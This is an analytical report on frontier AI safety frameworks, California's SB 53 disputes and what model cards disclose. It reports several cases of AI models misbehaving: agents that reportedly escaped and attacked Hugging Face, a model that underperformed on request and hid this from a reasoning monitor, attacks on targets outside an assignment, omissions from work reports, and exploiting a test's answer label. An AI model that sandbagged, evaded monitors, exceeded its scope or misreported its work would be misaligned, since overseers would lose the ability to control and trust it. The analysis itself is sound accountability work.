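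OpenAI defines three risk tiers for each of these except harmful manipulation, where it says its approach is still exploratory. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives only in narrow situations that a tester has set up. A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, even when overseers monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

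In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI had rated all of them under the older Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity. Readers can match some of these ratings to the tiers themselves, since a Critical cyber rating and Tier 3 for cyber offense both describe a model that can carry out advanced attacks on its own.

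Loss of control is harder to translate because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. The framework's self-improvement category partly overlaps with it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes long chapters on alignment and monitoring. So OpenAI published relevant evidence on Astra, but readers have to work out the tier themselves.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This answer is weak, because OpenAI wrote in the newer document that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law, which makes it the document OpenAI must comply with.

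OpenAI has a better defence, which is that leaving out a number may not break the framework as worded. OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It also promised to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reporting, but did not specify that these would include the tiers.

The statute is more demanding because it requires a summary of each catastrophic-risk assessment a company makes under its framework, with the results. OpenAI states in its framework that it estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control harms, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it did this for GPT-5.6 and Astra, it had to publish a summary of the outcome at launch, and if it didn't, it departed from its framework. To rebut the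 allegation, OpenAI would have to show that the existing chapters amount to such a summary or that it published one elsewhere.

The allegation is weakest for the June preview. OpenAI gave that version to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and continued testing during the preview. If the preview was mainly for evaluation, it was not a deployment under SB 53 and required no report, although OpenAI published one.

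OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, again includes a Preparedness assessment covering biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both new models, Astra and Sol, are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risk, and that Astra is also rated High for self-improvement. High is a Preparedness level, not one of the disputed tiers, although the headline calls it a tier. The ratings don't show whether OpenAI also assigned Frontier Governance tiers, so they don't settle the complaint.

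### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted against OpenAI, but mainly over a cyberattack. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. By the end of September it had opened a formal investigation into an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

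Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet in July and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office.

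The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices in general, so Bonta could use it to allege breaches of other statutes. However, his central allegations concern how OpenAI contained and monitored its models, not what it left out of system cards.

SB 53 may not fit the Hugging Face attack well. Under the statute, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though some deception of the developer and any catastrophic harm also count. The statute also doesn't require a transparency report for an experimental model that the company has not released outside the company. But OpenAI's framework covers some risks from internal use, so the attack might still raise a question of compliance.

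### Who should write the rules

SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. Before the law took effect, the main worry was that they would ignore inconvenient ones. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a bigger danger in models that act on their own. Either way, a company that had to comply with its framework would be wise to write such an exemption into it first.

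Anthropic is Gallagher's main example of a company promising less. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had been the strongest commitment of its kind, Anthropic promised to put particular safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a given capability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, shortly before the law took effect, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the core commitment to pause from that policy too.

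Anthropic was unusually candid about the February change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that they had them could force a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

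I find Karnofsky's argument persuasive as a case against strict promises that a single company enforces on itself. A company that can report a dangerous result without having to stop work may be more willing to report it. But accepting this argument also means conceding much of the critics' point that commercial pressure affects the people who interpret test results.

There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents. OpenAI says it uses its Preparedness Framework to develop its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Lawyers would probably remove anything experimental from a document if any sentence in it could lead to a penalty. But the public then has to compare two sets of rules, and only the less ambitious one is clearly enforceable.

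Even the voluntary rules were thin by the standards of other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for such a young field, but the scores give some idea of how much a company can leave out and still have a framework.

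Gallagher proposes having someone else write the standards, as in accounting. In the United States, an independent board overseen by a federal regulator sets the accounting rules for public companies. Auditors alone would not be enough, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its own compliance framework would probably find that the company had complied.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has said that SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones, so technologists should lead. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, argues along similar lines that acting early risks locking in bad rules while waiting leaves the public exposed, so the law should first generate evidence. Under this approach, companies design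 their own practices and disclose the results, governments check those disclosures, and later laws can draw on the lessons. The report describes SB 53 as a first step and calls for stronger evaluation and incident reporting. Ball, who advised on it, has since joined OpenAI, and one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, which is a reason to read the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

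The Carnegie argument depends on companies disclosing enough for others to learn from. Flexible rules can produce useful evidence even when each company tests differently, but future legislators can learn very little from a missing loss-of-control result. Verification is also limited, because SB 53 gives the state confidential summaries and incident reports and protects whistleblowers, but does not require an independent audit. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed.

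## What the cards of late 2026 contain and what an outsider can check

By the autumn of 2026 most leading models came with a card, and readers now complained more about unmanageable documents than missing ones. For *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (2026), Campsie, Hall and wisdom gathered 22 cards containing about 476,000 words and found them hard to compare, even for someone willing to read them all. Companies often run different tests, and when two report the same test, they may have used different versions, tools or settings.

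### Length, coverage and dates

The table below compares OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*, all from 2026. The word count for Astra's card comes from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 28,000 words | More than 90 pages | 8 pages |
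| Severe risks assessed | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; manipulation; loss of control | The same four as Google |
| Outside testers | Five named organisations and four unnamed firms | A section on outside testing for each kind of misuse | Unnamed |
| Release | 3 September | 30 September, to selected partners | Already public when xAI wrote the card |
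| Date of document | 3 September, amended three times that month | October | 7 April |

Google has changed the most. Its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, eighteen months earlier, was six pages long, according to press reports. In November 2025, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The Argon report has a separate chapter on loss of control, which starts on page 63 and runs to at least page 92.

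Anthropic's cards are the longest on average in Campsie and colleagues' collection. The collection's system cards average 30,700 words, more than OpenAI's longest, so the average Anthropic card must be longer than any card OpenAI has published. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, in the same week as Astra. Free Systems lists all three only under September, so readers can't use its list to detect a delay of a few days. xAI has expanded its documentation since April. Campsie and colleagues call Grok 4.6, from August, the first Grok model with an extensive card.

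The Grok 4.20 card is short, but outsiders can check parts of it. xAI measured dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry with benchmarks it describes as public, so another laboratory could put the same questions to the model. That laboratory could test only the version on sale, however, whereas xAI tested Grok without its safeguards. A reader can find at least one mistake without running any tests. xAI writes that Grok 4.20 does worse than humans on a set of questions about genetic cloning, but its table gives the model 67% and the humans 60%. The statement would have been true of Grok 4, which scored 45%, so xAI may have carried it over from older text.

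OpenAI relies more on unpublished tests, for the good reason that a model may have seen published questions during training. OpenAI suspects that such exposure inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. The tests that outsiders can most easily rerun are therefore also the most likely to overstate a model's abilities.

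### When access comes in stages

Google first gave Argon to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners and promised wider access after further testing, starting with paying subscribers (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). The partners joined through Google's Fairwind Program and got the model without its usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list dates Argon's card 13 October, the same day Dragan and Popa (2026) published Google's post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The list records updates as well as first publication, so there may have been an earlier version of the card. If there wasn't one, the partners had Argon for about two weeks before the public could read about its risks.

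California's SB 53 allows such a gap if the partners were mainly evaluating the model for Google, because no report was due yet. If they were using it to defend their own networks, the report was due on 30 September.

The duty to publish should probably begin when anyone outside the company starts using the model for real work. A short statement of the main risks and test results would be enough at that stage, with the full report due before wider access. This is practicable, since OpenAI published a card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June. There is a decent argument for waiting until broad release, because a full report might soon have gone out of date, as with the Gemini 2.5 Pro previews, and a few vetted defenders are unlikely to misuse the model. But those defenders had the version with the fewest restrictions, and a "small group" can grow a lot before a company calls it a release.

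### Following one finding from start to finish

Biological and chemical risk is a good test of how far a reader can follow a company's reasoning. Google's Argon report has twelve pages on weapons of mass destruction. They cover, in order, threat modelling, an assessment against Google's capability thresholds, additional tests, outside testing, a check for deliberate underperformance, and a conclusion. OpenAI's argument about Astra has most of the same steps, and its numbers show where the evidence is strong and where it is lacking.

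OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and what is stopping them. Its High threshold covers a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI assumes that the main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially the kind that people learn by doing and rarely write down. A reader can judge whether this is plausible and whether the tests match it. OpenAI also worked out three detailed scenarios, but because these could help an attacker, it showed them only to selected outsiders, and the public has to trust that they are realistic.

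OpenAI then ran four tests of this practical knowledge. Astra refused to answer many of the questions, which would make it look less capable than it is, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as correct.

| Test | Score | Counting refusals as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
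| Unwritten lab knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The table supports OpenAI's report that Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but it also shows that one of those passes depends on how refusals are treated. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests that Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and is considering retiring them. The thresholds come from human experts' scores, and OpenAI gives the number of experts for three of the tests (36, 19 and 12). Readers can't inspect the unpublished questions or see how well a score on any of these tests predicts success in a real laboratory.

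Even the virology test, which several organisations use, does not produce one agreed score. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the questions, scored a pre-release version of Astra at 57.8% after excluding the questions the model refused. In its card, xAI reports 54% for Grok 4.20 without safeguards. A reader comparing the cards could conclude that Astra is slightly or well ahead of Grok, depending on which Astra figure they used.

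For the higher Critical threshold, which concerns helping experts create new threats, OpenAI used four other tests based on predicting laboratory results. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI set their thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, a process it admits was difficult. This part of the argument therefore depends heavily on judgment, which OpenAI acknowledges.

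SecureBio also tested Astra with safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own refusal test, the model scored 99.8% for severe requests and 97% for requests that could serve either good or bad purposes. The tests differ, and a request the model doesn't refuse won't always get a dangerous answer. Still, the safeguards would seem more effective to a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures, which is a strong argument for including outside results.

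OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High, as a precaution, and that further laboratory studies might change this. This conclusion follows from the published scores. It is much harder to check whether the safeguards are good enough, because the public text on them summarizes a more detailed internal report.

A model that deliberately underperforms could undermine every capability test in the card. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI writes that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The experiment makes a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, although it shows only that Astra can underperform on request, not that it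 does so unprompted. Google sensibly addresses underperformance in its chapter on weapons, just before the conclusion. OpenAI puts its underperformance results in the chapter on monitoring and its biology tests in the next one, so readers have to connect the two themselves.

Outside testers could help with this, but they often get little time. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days with Astra. Depending on how long the model reasoned, 41% to 51% of samples included a stated suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehavior it saw substantial evidence either way. The review described in *Lessons from External Review* took about four person-months and covered a single Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but the reviewers still had only limited contact with the company.

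### What a completeness score measures

Two projects from December 2025 scored the documentation of many models at once. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) first examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. The project then built a scoring scheme with eight sections, in which safety evaluation counts for 25% and critical risks for 20%. It used language models to score 50 models by consensus from their public documents, at a total cost of less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

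*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company builds a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the indicators had also changed. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

Within one month, xAI was among the best companies in the Atlas and joint last in the Index. Both results can be right because the two rankings measure different things. The Atlas gives nearly half its weight to safety and risk, which xAI's cards do cover, though briefly. The Index also covers training data, computing power and the model's use after release, where companies disclose least.

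Neither score measures how good a company's tests were. A scorer looking for a section on manipulation would find one in the Grok 4.20 card, but it consists of a game in which Grok tries to trick a weaker model into saying a codeword. xAI calls it "a particularly simple manipulation benchmark". The mistake about genetic cloning would not lower either score. The same is true of a fault OpenAI found in one of its retired biology tests, where some trial versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from a label left in the test's software. OpenAI found the fault by reading transcripts, which isn't required for any completeness score.

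A card can also report unfavorable results. OpenAI disclosed in November that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and that it had become less resistant to jailbreaks in testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI with reporting the jailbreak problem plainly. But he argued that similar scores on most alignment tests were a sign that alignment was getting worse, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. He could be right even if a card earned a perfect score for disclosure.

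### Two corrections

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and amended its alignment chapter six days later, adding a warning that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model will be reliable elsewhere. The warning applies to some of Astra's most impressive results, which were failure rates of zero. In one test, OpenAI planted decoy targets that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. But in a different simulation, the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

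The amendment seems mostly to OpenAI's credit. OpenAI dated and described each change, and did so again on 22 September, when it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had misconfigured. Companies that never amend their cards are not necessarily more accurate. But people deciding whether to use Astra in its first week got the claim of better alignment with less of the warning, which was general enough that OpenAI could have written it before launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), from launch day, still lacks the sentence about the limits of the tests that the amended card has in the same place. OpenAI also removed a chart, saying that this would reduce confusion.

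In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and said it understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This was a serious fault, because faster research leaves less time to prepare safeguards for the next model. It also took three months to become public. But Anthropic was probably not trying to hide the problem, since METR could criticize the report publicly and Anthropic had given it internal data for a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

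Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The public therefore can't check either METR's conclusion or Anthropic's, but it does have a second opinion from an organisation with less reason to play the problem down. An outside review like this may be the best available check on facts that a company can't safely publish, provided the reviewer can see the raw data and is free to disagree in public.

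### The case for a narrow card

The most enthusiastic praise for a card in late 2026 went to the one for an OpenAI classifier that looks for images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI released the classifier on 16 November, free to organisations it has vetted. The card (OpenAI, 2026) covers intended uses, known limitations, performance across demographic groups and how often flagged images really show abuse, which is close to what the 2018 proposal for model cards asked for. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that proposal, also co-wrote *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), which welcomed the card. Two of her co-authors on that paper, Camille François and Juliet Shen, have worked at ROOST, a nonprofit whose review software supported the classifier from launch, so they had some stake in its release.

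Rodriguez and colleagues argue that platforms had been depending on a handful of opaque classifiers, and that error figures let them use such a tool effectively. OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That would make a flagged image about twice as likely to show abuse. Platforms can use such figures to work out how many reviewers they need and how many innocent users they might wrongly suspect.

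Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's tests, since possessing the abuse images is a crime in most countries. But platforms that use the classifier can check part of the result, because their reviewers look at what it flags. At fal, one of the early partners, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Platforms can't as easily check what the classifier misses, so they still depend on the card for that.

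A general-purpose model is used for many tasks and has no single error rate, so its card can't be this tidy throughout, but parts of it could be. A hospital, a bank and a software company each use such a model for a few specific tasks, and error rates for those tasks would be more useful to them than another hundred pages on the model as a whole.
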